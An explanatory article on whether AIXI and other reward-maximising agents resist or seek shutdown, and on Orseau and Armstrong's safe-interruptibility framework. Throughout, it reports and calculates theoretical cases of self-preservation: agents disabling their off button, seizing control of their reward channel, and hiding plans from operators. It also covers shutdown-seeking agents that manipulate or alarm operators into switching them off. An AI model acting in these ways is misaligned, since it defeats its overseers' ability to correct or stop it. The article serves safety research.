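# Safe interruptibility and shutdown behaviour of AIXI and other universal reinforcement learners

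## What are AIXI and shutdown, in the terms of reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from reward. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. AIXI is the theoretical limit of this idea. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent that can learn in any environment a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build AIXI, because it requires calculations that no computer can finish. But its definition is short and exact, so theorists can prove how it would behave, and they have studied several questions about its behaviour, including whether it would let people switch it off.

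### Agents, environments and value

At each time step t, the agent picks an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give the standard definitions of a policy and an environment. A policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible next action, given any history. An environment, ν, assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given any history and action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability that this policy, in this environment, produces that history.

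*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes the environment as a program on an idealised computer that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observations and rewards on another. The program may keep any amount of memory in between. Most of reinforcement learning makes stronger assumptions, for example that the next percept depends only on the current state, or that the agent can always get back to where it was. AIXI's setting drops these assumptions, so the environment may contain a trap that no action leads out of, or be a room with an off switch.

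The agent's aim is to maximise value, which is expected future reward with later rewards counting for less. For a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of a policy after a given history is the expectation of

(1 − γ) × (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …).

The factor in front keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so an agent that earns 0.6 at every step has value 0.6. Some authors drop the factor, which rescales all values equally and doesn't change any preference between policies. The discount determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. With γ = 0.99, rewards 459 or more steps ahead together receive less than 1% of the total weight.

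### AI-mu and AIXI

AI-mu is an agent that knows the true environment, μ, from the start and follows the policy with the highest value in μ. If pressing a certain button ends its operation, its model already includes that fact. AI-mu is a useful baseline because it shows what a reward maximiser would do if it knew its environment fully.

AIXI has to find out. It starts with a list of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a prior weight w_ν greater than zero. Its prediction for the next percept is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, the Bayes mixture ξ:

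ξ(e_t | h, a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) × ν(e_t | h, a_t).

Here h is the history so far and w_ν(h) is the posterior weight of ν. This weight equals the prior weight times the probability that ν assigned to the percepts in h (holding the agent's actions fixed), divided by the probability that the whole mixture assigned to them. Candidates that predicted well gain weight, and the others lose it.

The agent is AIXI when its list of candidates contains every computable environment and each environment ν has weight 2^−K(ν). K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, and these weights are called the universal prior. The list also contains some defective environments, whose probabilities add up to less than one, and these matter for how AIXI represents its own death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter,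 2016) uses this construction. AIXI is then the policy with the highest value in ξ, just as AI-mu is the policy with the highest value in μ.

To illustrate the updating, suppose there were only two candidates. In the first, pulling a lever always gives a reward of 1. In the second, it gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the shortest program for it is two bits longer. Those two bits make its prior weight four times smaller, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 once scaled to add up to one. If a pull gives 1, the weights become proportional to 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.89 and 0.11 after rescaling. If a pull gives 0, the first candidate's weight falls to zero, because that outcome had probability zero under it, and no later rewards can raise it.

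AIXI takes these future updates into account when it plans, so an action that would settle an important uncertainty can have high value even if it earns little reward at once. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI explores only for this reason and stops exploring when it is certain enough. They describe AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

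*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, but adds that AIXI never converges to acting optimally if its universal prior is badly chosen. There are many universal priors, because program length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, explain that if the prior makes exploration seem to sacrifice too much reward, the agent never tries the actions that would correct its beliefs. So AI-mu's behaviour around an off switch depends on what the switch really does, while AIXI's depends on its prior and its experience so far.

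### Why study an agent nobody can run?

AIXI is uncomputable because its weights are uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for something requires knowing what every shorter program would eventually output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs ever finish (the halting problem). Some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues describe them as impractical.

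They study AIXI because it is an upper bound on machine intelligence. Researchers can extrapolate from existing systems, at the risk that much stronger systems turn out to be quite different, or they can work down from the theoretical limit. Kim and Lee call AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI. Ebtekar and Cohen find it suitable for the same purpose, partly because large neural networks also tend towards simple explanations, a tendency that the universal prior idealises. AIXI is also useful for studying off switches because, if a safety property fails for an agent with unlimited computing power, more computing power alone cannot provide it.

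AIXI's candidate environments are all computable and AIXI itself is not, so none of them contains AIXI. This matters for shutdown because a real off switch works on the machine that runs the agent, and AIXI has no hypotheses about that machine, only about which percepts follow which actions. Martin and colleagues also warn that the computable agents people actually build may behave in ways that an analysis of uncomputable ones misses. I take the theorems as evidence about what reward maximisation implies under stated assumptions, not as forecasts of how products will behave.

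### The plain argument for resisting an off switch

The argument is older than the theorems and needs very little mathematics. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), an essay on his website, gives the reasoning. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which it is unplugged scores very low, and a robot that maximises its expected score acquires the subgoal of preventing that future. Omohundro (2016) later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends.

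The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument in a more general and more guarded form. An agent with a goal about the future can often further that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom limits the claim to "a fairly wide range of conditions" and notes that software which can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. He also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, while the argument requires only a calculation about means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, later tested the wider thesis that very different goals lead to similar means. Applying decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires, Gallow found some biases of this kind, including one towards preserving present desires.

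Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 earns 0.5 at each step while it runs and nothing once it stops, and an operator will switch it off in ten steps. If it keeps working until then, its value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99^10), about 0.05. If it spends those ten steps disabling the switch, earning nothing meanwhile, and then works undisturbed, its value is 0.5 × 0.99^10, about 0.45. Disabling the switch therefore has the higher value, even though the calculation includes no separate term for survival.

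The numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on three conditions. The agent's model must include the operator's plan, some available action must change the outcome, and running must score higher than having stopped. The third condition depends on where the designers set zero on the reward scale. AI-mu meets the first condition by definition, while AIXI meets it only if its prior and history put enough weight on environments where the switch works.

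### Two ways to model a stop

So far shutdown has been an event in the environment, and Martin and colleagues treat it the same way. Each history and action leads to shutdown with some probability, and the best policy depends on that probability as it does on the probability of any other consequence. They model shutdown in two ways. In the first, the environment returns no further percept, so the policy has no complete history to act on and the interaction ends. In the second, the agent enters a state it can never leave, where it receives the same percept and a reward of zero at every step. They prove that an agent that maximises value behaves identically in both.

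In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong instead model an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. When an interruption begins, a policy that the designers chose takes over and selects the agent's actions. When the interruption ends, the agent's own policy, called the base policy, resumes. The designers' policy might make a robot step back from the edge of a cliff or stop all movement. The environment's rule doesn't change, and the agent keeps receiving percepts as usual. In the record, it looks as though the agent chose those actions itself. A human pressing a red button is still an event in the world, but the change of policy that follows is built into the agent.

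Permanent shutdown and repeated interruption are different problems, and a theorem about one does not apply to the other. An agent cannot learn from a permanent shutdown after it happens, so the question is what the agent does beforehand to cause or prevent it. Interruptions can happen to the same learner hundreds of times, and the concern is what it learns from them.

### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong's opening example shows what goes wrong when interruptions enter the picture as events in the environment. A robot works at a warehouse. It can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. The designers set the outdoor reward higher because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it does a human has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it back inside, which earns it 0. (The robot starts up again afterwards,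 so this is an interruption even though the example calls it a shutdown.)

Without interventions, an outdoor trip earns a reward of 1, so the robot should prefer it to sorting, which earns 0.6. If the human intervenes on half the trips, a trip earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average, and sorting is better. Sorting is better whenever the human intervenes on more than 40 per cent of trips. These figures are rewards per job and leave out the step of going outside, which has a reward of 0 in the example. Counting that step for every box would lower the outdoor reward to 0.5 per step even in dry weather, so the intended comparison has to exclude it.

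A Bayesian learner can learn to stay inside faster than these averages suggest. Orseau and Armstrong do not work through this example, but it follows from the definitions. Suppose the robot has two candidate environments with prior weights 0.8 and 0.2. In the first, outdoor trips always give a reward of 1, and in the second they do so only half the time and otherwise give 0. A trip then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the robot goes out. The first time it rains, the trip gives a reward of 0. This rules out the first environment, so the expected reward of a trip falls to 0.5, and the robot stays inside from then on. It has made no mistake given the rewards it receives, but the human's interventions have become part of the task it is learning, and the designers meant them to lie outside it.

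Sorting too many boxes is a small nuisance, but the same learning process also gives the robot a reason to do worse things. If it could go out with the red button disabled, each trip would be worth 1 again, 0.4 more than it can get by sorting. Orseau and Armstrong name disabling the button as the sort of behaviour an agent may learn in the long run.

Deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's data is not a general fix. It would work in the warehouse, because the rain has nothing to do with how well the robot carries boxes. The Alignment Forum post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives a counterexample in which an interruption occurs every time the agent enters a certain state. In a simpler example of my own, an action succeeds half the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise leads to a dangerous state that earns nothing, where a human always interrupts the agent. If the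 interrupted episodes are deleted, only successes remain, so the learner values the action at 1 instead of 0.5 and prefers it to a safe job worth 0.6.

Modelling the intervention as an override changes the robot's recorded history. When it starts to rain and the human presses the button, the designers' policy makes the robot drive itself back inside. The history now shows the action "go inside" with a reward of 0. It doesn't show the robot carrying a box for no reward, so the estimate for carrying can stay at 1. Orseau and Armstrong say that this solves half of the problem. The other half depends on how the robot scores the decision to go outside. If it uses the value of what it actually did next, the forced returns lower the average to 0.5 again and it stays indoors. If it uses the value of the best action it could have taken next, the forced returns don't lower the score. They call a learner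 safely interruptible if its base policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task despite the interruptions.

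## Does AIXI avoid being shut down?

Whether AIXI tries to prevent a permanent shutdown depends on the probability its candidate environments assign to it and on the value of having stopped. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping has the lowest possible value, and AIXI gives up some reward to avoid a shutdown it considers likely enough. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the same agent looks for ways to stop. Both conclusions depend on one interpretation of a technical detail in AIXI's definition. Hutter, who helped propose that interpretation, has since questioned it.

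### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's candidate environments are programs, and after a certain history some of them may compute forever without printing the next percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that AIXI cannot exclude these programs because no algorithm can identify the ones that always produce a next percept. Programs that can stop producing percepts assign probabilities whose total may be less than one, and such an assignment is called a semimeasure.

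Suppose that after some history and action an environment gives probability 0.5 to a percept with reward 1, probability 0.3 to a percept with reward 0, and nothing to any other percept. A probability of 0.2 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the chance that no percept arrives and the agent dies at this step. They call the missing amount the semimeasure loss:

L_ν(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h, a).

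AIXI estimates its chance of dying by averaging the semimeasure losses of its candidate environments, weighted by their posterior weights. Treating semimeasure loss as the probability of death doesn't limit the kinds of shutdown the theory can describe, because every pattern of death probabilities over time has a matching semimeasure.

Martin and colleagues prove that this kind of death is equivalent to a permanent state with a reward of zero. They take an environment with missing probability and build a companion environment without any. The companion adds one percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0. Its probability at each step is the probability missing from the original, and once it appears, it repeats at every later step. All other percepts keep their old probabilities.

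The value of a policy is a sum over possible futures, with each discounted reward weighted by the probability of the percepts leading up to it. Rewards that arrive before any death percept have the same size and probability in both environments, so they contribute the same amount. The death percepts add terms to the companion environment's sum, but the reward in each is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and the best policy in one is also best in the other. So AIXI values its own death at exactly 0, although no designer chose that number and nothing in the agent represents death explicitly.

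### How the reward range changes the agent's behaviour

Martin and colleagues work out when AI-mu, the agent that knows its true environment, takes an action that leads to certain and immediate death. Such an action has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative and at least one available action has a value above 0, AI-mu does not take the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent running has a value below 0, so AI-mu takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

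For example, suppose an agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step for as long as it runs. Running has value 0.5 and death has value 0, so the agent avoids death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, running has value −0.5 while death still has value 0, so the agent prefers to die.

Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't normally change a reinforcement learner's behaviour, because it lowers the value of all policies by the same amount. Here it does, because the subtraction only affects rewards the agent receives, and a dead agent receives none. The designers could undo the effect by modelling death as an explicit state with a reward of −1. Otherwise, a team that gives a robot rewards from 0 to 1 and a team that gives it penalties from −1 to 0 may believe they have set the same task, when the first robot has an incentive to avoid being shut down and the second has an incentive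 to seek it.

The self-preservation theorem covers only actions that are certain to kill the agent at once. When death is merely possible, the agent weighs the risk against the reward. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a perilous action that gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing the safe action has value 1. Always choosing the perilous one has value 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, because the chance of still being alive also halves at every step, so the agent chooses the safe action. By the same formula, it would choose the perilous action if the reward for that action were more than 3, even though the agent's rewards are positive and it would soon die.

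### Why survival makes AIXI more confident

AI-mu knows its chance of dying, but AIXI has to estimate it, and the evidence it can collect is one-sided. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment with its safe twin, which predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but scales their probabilities up to sum to one. Each time the agent survives a risk of death, the twin has given the percept a higher probability than the risky environment did, so AIXI shifts weight towards the twin. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and the agent doesn't update after dying.

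Suppose the true chance of death is 0.1 per step, and AIXI begins with equal weight on the risky environment and its twin. Each step it survives multiplies the ratio of the risky environment's weight to the twin's by 0.9. After 50 steps the ratio is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. AIXI then estimates its chance of dying at the next step as about 0.0005, which is 200 times too low. AI-mu would still use the correct figure of 0.1.

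With a universal prior and any computable true environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the sequence of actions it takes, whatever the real chance is. The proof adds up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe twin over all time steps, and shows that the total is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for the twin. Because this total is finite, the differences must go to zero. The theorem describes an agent that is still running, though, and in the example only about one run in 200 reaches step 50.

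AIXI may still expect to die if it acts differently. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so this environment and an otherwise identical one in which jumping is safe make the same predictions about what it will observe. Their relative weights therefore never change, and AIXI continues to think that jumping might kill it. Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it would survive every action.

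This means that AIXI can't learn from its own experience that a shutdown button works. It either starts with that belief or gets it indirectly. The theorems don't rule out the indirect route, because a short program might predict AIXI's percepts from something AIXI can watch, such as other robots that stop moving when someone presses their buttons.

### When does disabling the button pay?

Martin and colleagues don't analyse a button that the agent can disable, but the calculation needs only the value formula and the zero value of death. Let an agent earn 0.8 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. The operators may shut it down at the next step, with probability q, and if they don't do it then they never will. The agent can keep working, or it can spend the present step disabling the button, which earns nothing now and removes the risk. The present step has weight 0.1 in the value formula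 and all later steps together have weight 0.9, so the values are

working: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.72q

disabling: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Disabling the button has the higher value when 0.72q > 0.08, or q > 1/9 (about 0.11). The general threshold is (1 − γ)/γ, which does not depend on the size of the reward. A more far-sighted agent with γ = 0.99 disables the button once the risk exceeds about 1%. An agent with γ = 0.5 never disables it, because its threshold is 1 and the risk cannot exceed 1.

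AI-mu would know q, but AIXI has to average over its candidate environments. Suppose it considers two possibilities. Either the button works and the chance of shutdown at the next step is 0.2, or the button is a dummy and the chance is zero. If AIXI gives weight p to a working button, it estimates the risk as 0.2p, and disabling the button increases its expected reward once p exceeds about 0.56. Below that, AIXI leaves the button alone even if it works, because it gives that possibility too little weight. Some priors would also keep AIXI from disabling the button for other reasons, for instance by making every unfamiliar action look too dangerous to try.

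The thresholds fall steeply if the risk recurs at every step, because giving up one step of reward to disable the button then removes the risk from all later steps. An agent that knows the risk disables the button when the risk exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2%, per step. If a working button carries a recurring risk of 0.2, AIXI needs to assign a probability of only about 0.16 to the button working before it disables it.

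The recurring case also shows how the theorem about surviving applies to an off switch. Suppose AIXI starts with p = 0.5. If it can reach the button, it disables it immediately. A working button and a dummy then lead to the same percepts, so p stays at 0.5, just as the belief about the cliff stays fixed. But if something keeps AIXI away from the button for the first eight steps and nobody presses it, each step multiplies the odds on a working button by 0.8, and p falls to about 0.14. AIXI then has no reason to disable the button even when it can, and if the button does work, AIXI is wrong about it. A designer could hardly rely on this effect, because a working button would have shut the agent down within those eight steps in about five cases out of six.

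### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this treats a program that prints no further percepts as a prediction of death. Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. The program may instead have failed as a predictor. On that view, the missing 0.2 in the earlier example represents total ignorance about what comes next.

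They express this ignorance with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all compatible with what the agent believes. Each distribution in the set assigns the missing probability to possible continuations of the history in its own way. The agent still needs a rule for choosing between actions, and the rule they examine is pessimistic: it computes a policy's expected reward under every distribution in the set and takes the lowest. (The technical name for this quantity is the Choquet integral.)

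If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. A pessimistic agent then gives ignorance the same value, 0, that a mortal agent gives death, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that this leaves the usual value function unchanged. The button calculation still holds, because an agent in that example earns 0 while it works on the button.

With other reward ranges, the two readings give different results. In the perilous example the possible rewards are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the perilous policy worth more than 2/3. Their formula works out to 4/3, which is higher than the safe policy's value of 1, so the agent now takes the risk it used to avoid.

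The disagreement is sharpest for the suicide theorem. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers a policy's expected value by the same amount under every distribution in the credal set, so it also lowers the minimum by that amount and leaves the agent's preferences between policies unchanged. A pessimistic agent with rewards between −1 and 0 therefore resists the button just as much as one with rewards between 0 and 1, because its worst case is a reward of −1 forever. Wyeth and Hutter don't state this consequence, but it follows from their definitions. It means that AIXI seeks death under negative rewards only if missing probability represents death.

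They also concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The most common alternative, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly ignores the programs that have stopped producing output and rescales the predictions of the others to sum to one. An agent that did this would assign zero probability to its percepts stopping. If it modelled shutdown only as the end of its percepts, it would have no reason to use a step to disable the button.

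Under all three treatments, AIXI's hypotheses still include shutdown, because a computable environment can represent it as an ordinary state with zero reward that no action leads out of. Such an environment has no missing probability, so the three treatments agree about it. With rewards between 0 and 1, AIXI avoids that state whenever it gives such environments enough weight.

### Protecting the source of reward

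The calculation so far assumes that guarding against shutdown reduces the agent's reward. That assumption fails if the agent can set its own reward. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this case with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which changes the agent's inputs from the world in any way the agent specifies. A reward-seeking agent can set it to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. They estimate that the agent does so, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

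Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They compare a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, with a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box. In the case they analyse, the agent's code can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the reward to 0. An optimal reward-seeker uses the box to set its reward to 1 while its original code is intact, and receives 0 if the code is replaced. Its reward at each step therefore equals the survival agent's utility, so the two agents behave identically.

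Ring and Orseau offer this as an informal argument about agents that already know their environment, and they consider a change to the agent's code rather than a shutdown. The reasoning also applies to an off switch, because in Martin and colleagues' theory a program that earns zero reward forever has the same value as death. An agent with a delusion box can collect its reward of 1 while it disables a button, so it loses no reward by doing so. The threshold in the calculation above then drops from 0.11 to zero, which means that any chance of shutdown is enough reason to disable the button.

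Giving an agent an aim other than reward doesn't necessarily stop it from protecting itself. Ring and Orseau expect an agent with an ordinary goal either to pursue that goal in the world or to first look for a safe place to use the delusion box, which lets it alter its own inputs. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. A knowledge-seeking agent has no use for the box, because false inputs teach it nothing, but it still has to protect its code to keep learning.

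Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no special device is needed, because rewards are ambiguous from the start. Suppose an operator types in a 1 whenever a warehouse is tidy. The agent could hypothesise that it is rewarded for tidiness or for the number typed in, and all its experience so far fits both hypotheses. They predict different rewards only if someone types a 1 while the warehouse is a mess, and in that case the hypothesis about the typed number is correct. No observation can refute that hypothesis, and it gives the agent a reason to take control of the keyboard. The argument applies especially to AIXI, which by definition maximises the number in its percepts.

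In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that receives its reward through a camera. It would use all the energy it could get to build a fortress around the camera, leaving none for humans to live on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expects to tamper with its reward later has reason to stop anyone from turning off its computer, and to hide its plans from the operators until it tampers.

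Cohen and Hutter's conclusion depends on the assumptions that an agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions in total and puts the probability of catastrophe at more than 35 per cent, a personal estimate that is not part of the theorem-like argument. AIXI's unlimited computing power doesn't by itself meet these conditions. If none of its actions can affect the keyboard, the camera or the off switch, AIXI has the incentive but cannot act on it.

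### Making shutdown the goal

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that if an agent with negative rewards seeks its own shutdown, designers could use that tendency as a safety device. A suicidal agent would destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough, before it could improve itself further. This tripwire would work through the agent's own incentives, whereas others require someone to specify a forbidden act and watch for it, and a clever agent might get around the specification. Martin and colleagues add that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

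The survival theorem in "Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" creates a further difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss. If a suicidal AIXI presses a shutdown button that works only some of the time, and the agent keeps running, it assigns more probability to environments in which the button does nothing. After enough failures, it may give up on the button and try something more drastic.

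In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea for more realistic systems. They propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, and putting obstacles in its way that only a dangerous capability could overcome. For instance, the shutdown button could be in a safe with a cryptographic lock, which the operators offer to open in return for useful work. An AI that cannot hack does the work, while an AI that learns to hack opens the safe and shuts itself down.

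Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown has an advantage over ordinary goals because an AI that has shut down does nothing more, whereas an AI that has made the thousand paperclips it was asked for can always use more resources to check the count. They also think shutdown is an easy goal to train, because designers can reward an AI each time it presses a button. Such an AI might come to value only the button press and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it forever. As a possible remedy, they propose negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied.

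The main objection, from a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Nate Soares and colleagues, is that an AI that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. A calculation with negative rewards supports this. Suppose an agent receives −0.5 per step until it stops, with a discount factor of 0.9. If it does useful work, the operators shut it down after ten steps, and its value is −0.5 × (1 − 0.9^10), about −0.33. If it does something alarming, they shut it down after two steps, and its value is about −0.10, so the agent does something alarming. Making the work quicker to finish would narrow the gap, but operators naturally respond to danger by shutting the agent down at once, which rewards the alarming behaviour.

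In a draft posted on a forum, Goldstein and Robinson first answered that successful manipulation would do no significant harm, since the AI would merely end up switched off. That overlooks the harm the AI might do to persuade people. In the published version, they accept that an AI might behave as dangerously as it can to get itself shut down. They suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the operators cut the AI's computing power too low for further manipulation but don't yet turn it off.

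In the example, a slow shutdown of 30 steps would have a value of about −0.48, so useful work would be better. But the agent now has a reason to resist being slowed down, for example by hiding its part in the trouble or by making the threat so urgent that nobody dares to wait, so the original problem returns with a different switch. Goldstein and Robinson reply more generally that critics would have to show that no environment can prevent such behaviour, and that designers can learn from each failure because the failed AI is off. This defence is reasonable for systems that can cause annoyance at worst, but much weaker for an agent that can do serious damage before anyone reaches the switch. Goldstein and Robinson allow that superintelligent agents might be an exception.

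In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) considers an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down, and which helps people if it can't achieve that. He tries to make the easiest way to reach shutdown a harmless one by placing the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, fast shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Any capability that worries the designers should be enough to get the AI out of the inner sandbox. If they fear manipulation, they can include puzzles about what other people think, which are easier than actually manipulating someone and whose solution gives access to the button. If the AI manipulates its operators instead, the inner sandbox was too strong.

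This is the most direct answer to the objection, and it fits the calculation, because an agent that could stop in one step by solving a puzzle has no reason to make a threat that takes two steps. However, the designers must foresee every dangerous capability and give the agent an easier way to stop than using it, and Conitzer admits that they may not get all these judgements right. Soares and colleagues instead favour adjusting the agent's rewards until it is indifferent to the button. This would remove the motive for manipulation altogether, though Goldstein and Robinson expect indifference to be much harder to train.

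Conitzer also worries that operators will be tempted to restart the AI with a stronger inner sandbox after each shutdown, because an AI that keeps switching itself off does no work. Each time they remove an easy way for the AI to shut itself down, manipulating them becomes relatively more attractive to it.

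## What does it mean for a learner to be safely interruptible?

Orseau and Armstrong formalize the idea behind the warehouse example in a definition that applies to any computable environment, including those with traps. The definition specifies how interruptions change the agent's actions and what it means to learn the task despite them.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, takes the history and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high when the agent should give up control. It might return 1 when a robot's sensors detect a cliff edge, or when a signal arrives from the operator's remote control. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses the simplest case, in which I is 1 if the agent observes that the stop button is down and 0 if it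 is up. The interruption policy, π^INT, chooses the agent's actions during an interruption. The third part, θ_t, is a number between 0 and 1 that caps the probability of an interruption at time step t.

At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t × I(h), where h is the history, and its base policy π the rest of the time. The probability of an action a is therefore

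INT^θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) × π^INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) × π(a | h).

INT^θ is the interruption operator. It turns any base policy into an interruptible one.

Suppose the warehouse robot is outdoors in the rain. Its base policy would carry a box with probability 0.8 and go inside with probability 0.2, while the interruption policy always goes inside. If the operator presses the button, so that I(h) = 1, and θ_t is 0.9, the robot goes inside with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. Each step is a separate draw, so if the operator holds the button down for ten steps, the robot follows the interruption policy at all ten with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

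θ_t × I(h) is the probability that the override takes effect once somebody has pressed the button. Orseau and Armstrong add a remark to prevent readers from mistaking it for the probability of the press itself. I and θ belong to the agent, not to the environment. In the warehouse, rain on half the trips is a fact about the environment, whereas θ = 0.9 means that the robot's override works nine times out of ten. Designers can set θ but not the weather or the operator's habits, so a definition can place requirements on θ.

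*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes the virtual policy, which the algorithm has learned, from the empirical policy, which is what the agent actually does after any modification. The framework also covers modifications that depend on the learned policy, such as a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity before letting it act. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, by contrast, the interruption initiation function I depends only on the history, so a base policy can cause or avoid an interruption only by affecting the history.

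### The policy to aim for

With overrides in place, two policies could count as best. The optimal policy, π*, has the highest value in the true environment without overrides. The int-optimal policy, π_θ, is the base policy that earns the most reward when the overrides continue. Orseau and Armstrong measure learners against π*, although a designer might well want π_θ because it collects more reward in practice. They chose π* because, in the warehouse, π_θ stays indoors to avoid the rain and the operator.

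The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) describes a safely interruptible agent as one that acts as though it will never be interrupted again, however many interruptions it has already experienced. The post contrasts this with earlier work on making agents indifferent to changes in their goals. Here the operators change only the policy and leave the goal alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes a similar distinction, classing the definition as one of a corrigible policy, meaning one that accepts correction, rather than a corrigible reward function.

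### Optimality in the long run

No learner can match π* from the start, because it doesn't yet know its environment. In an environment with traps it may never catch up either, since one early mistake can put the best rewards permanently out of reach. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, therefore compare the learner with an optimal policy that starts from the learner's own situation. Let V(π, h) be the value of policy π in the true environment after history h, and let h_t be the history the learner has produced by step t. The gap at step t is

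V(π*, h_t) − V(π, h_t).

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps up to step t goes to zero. (When chance is involved, each condition must hold with probability one.) A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough. Suppose the gap is 0.5 on 1,000 of the first million steps, 10,000 of the first hundred million, and so on, and is negligible on all other steps. The average is 0.0005 after a million steps and keeps falling, so the policy can be weakly optimal, but it is not strongly optimal because gaps of 0.5 never stop occurring.

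Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy meets the strong condition in all deterministic computable environments. In the first environment of their proof, going up always gives a reward of ½ and going down gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must at some point stop going down for long stretches, because each stretch would put its value a fixed amount below the best policy's. The second environment is the same, except that after that point a long enough stretch of going down unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. The policy never makes such a stretch, so it observes exactly what it would in the first environment. Its value is at most ½, while the best policy's is at least ¾.

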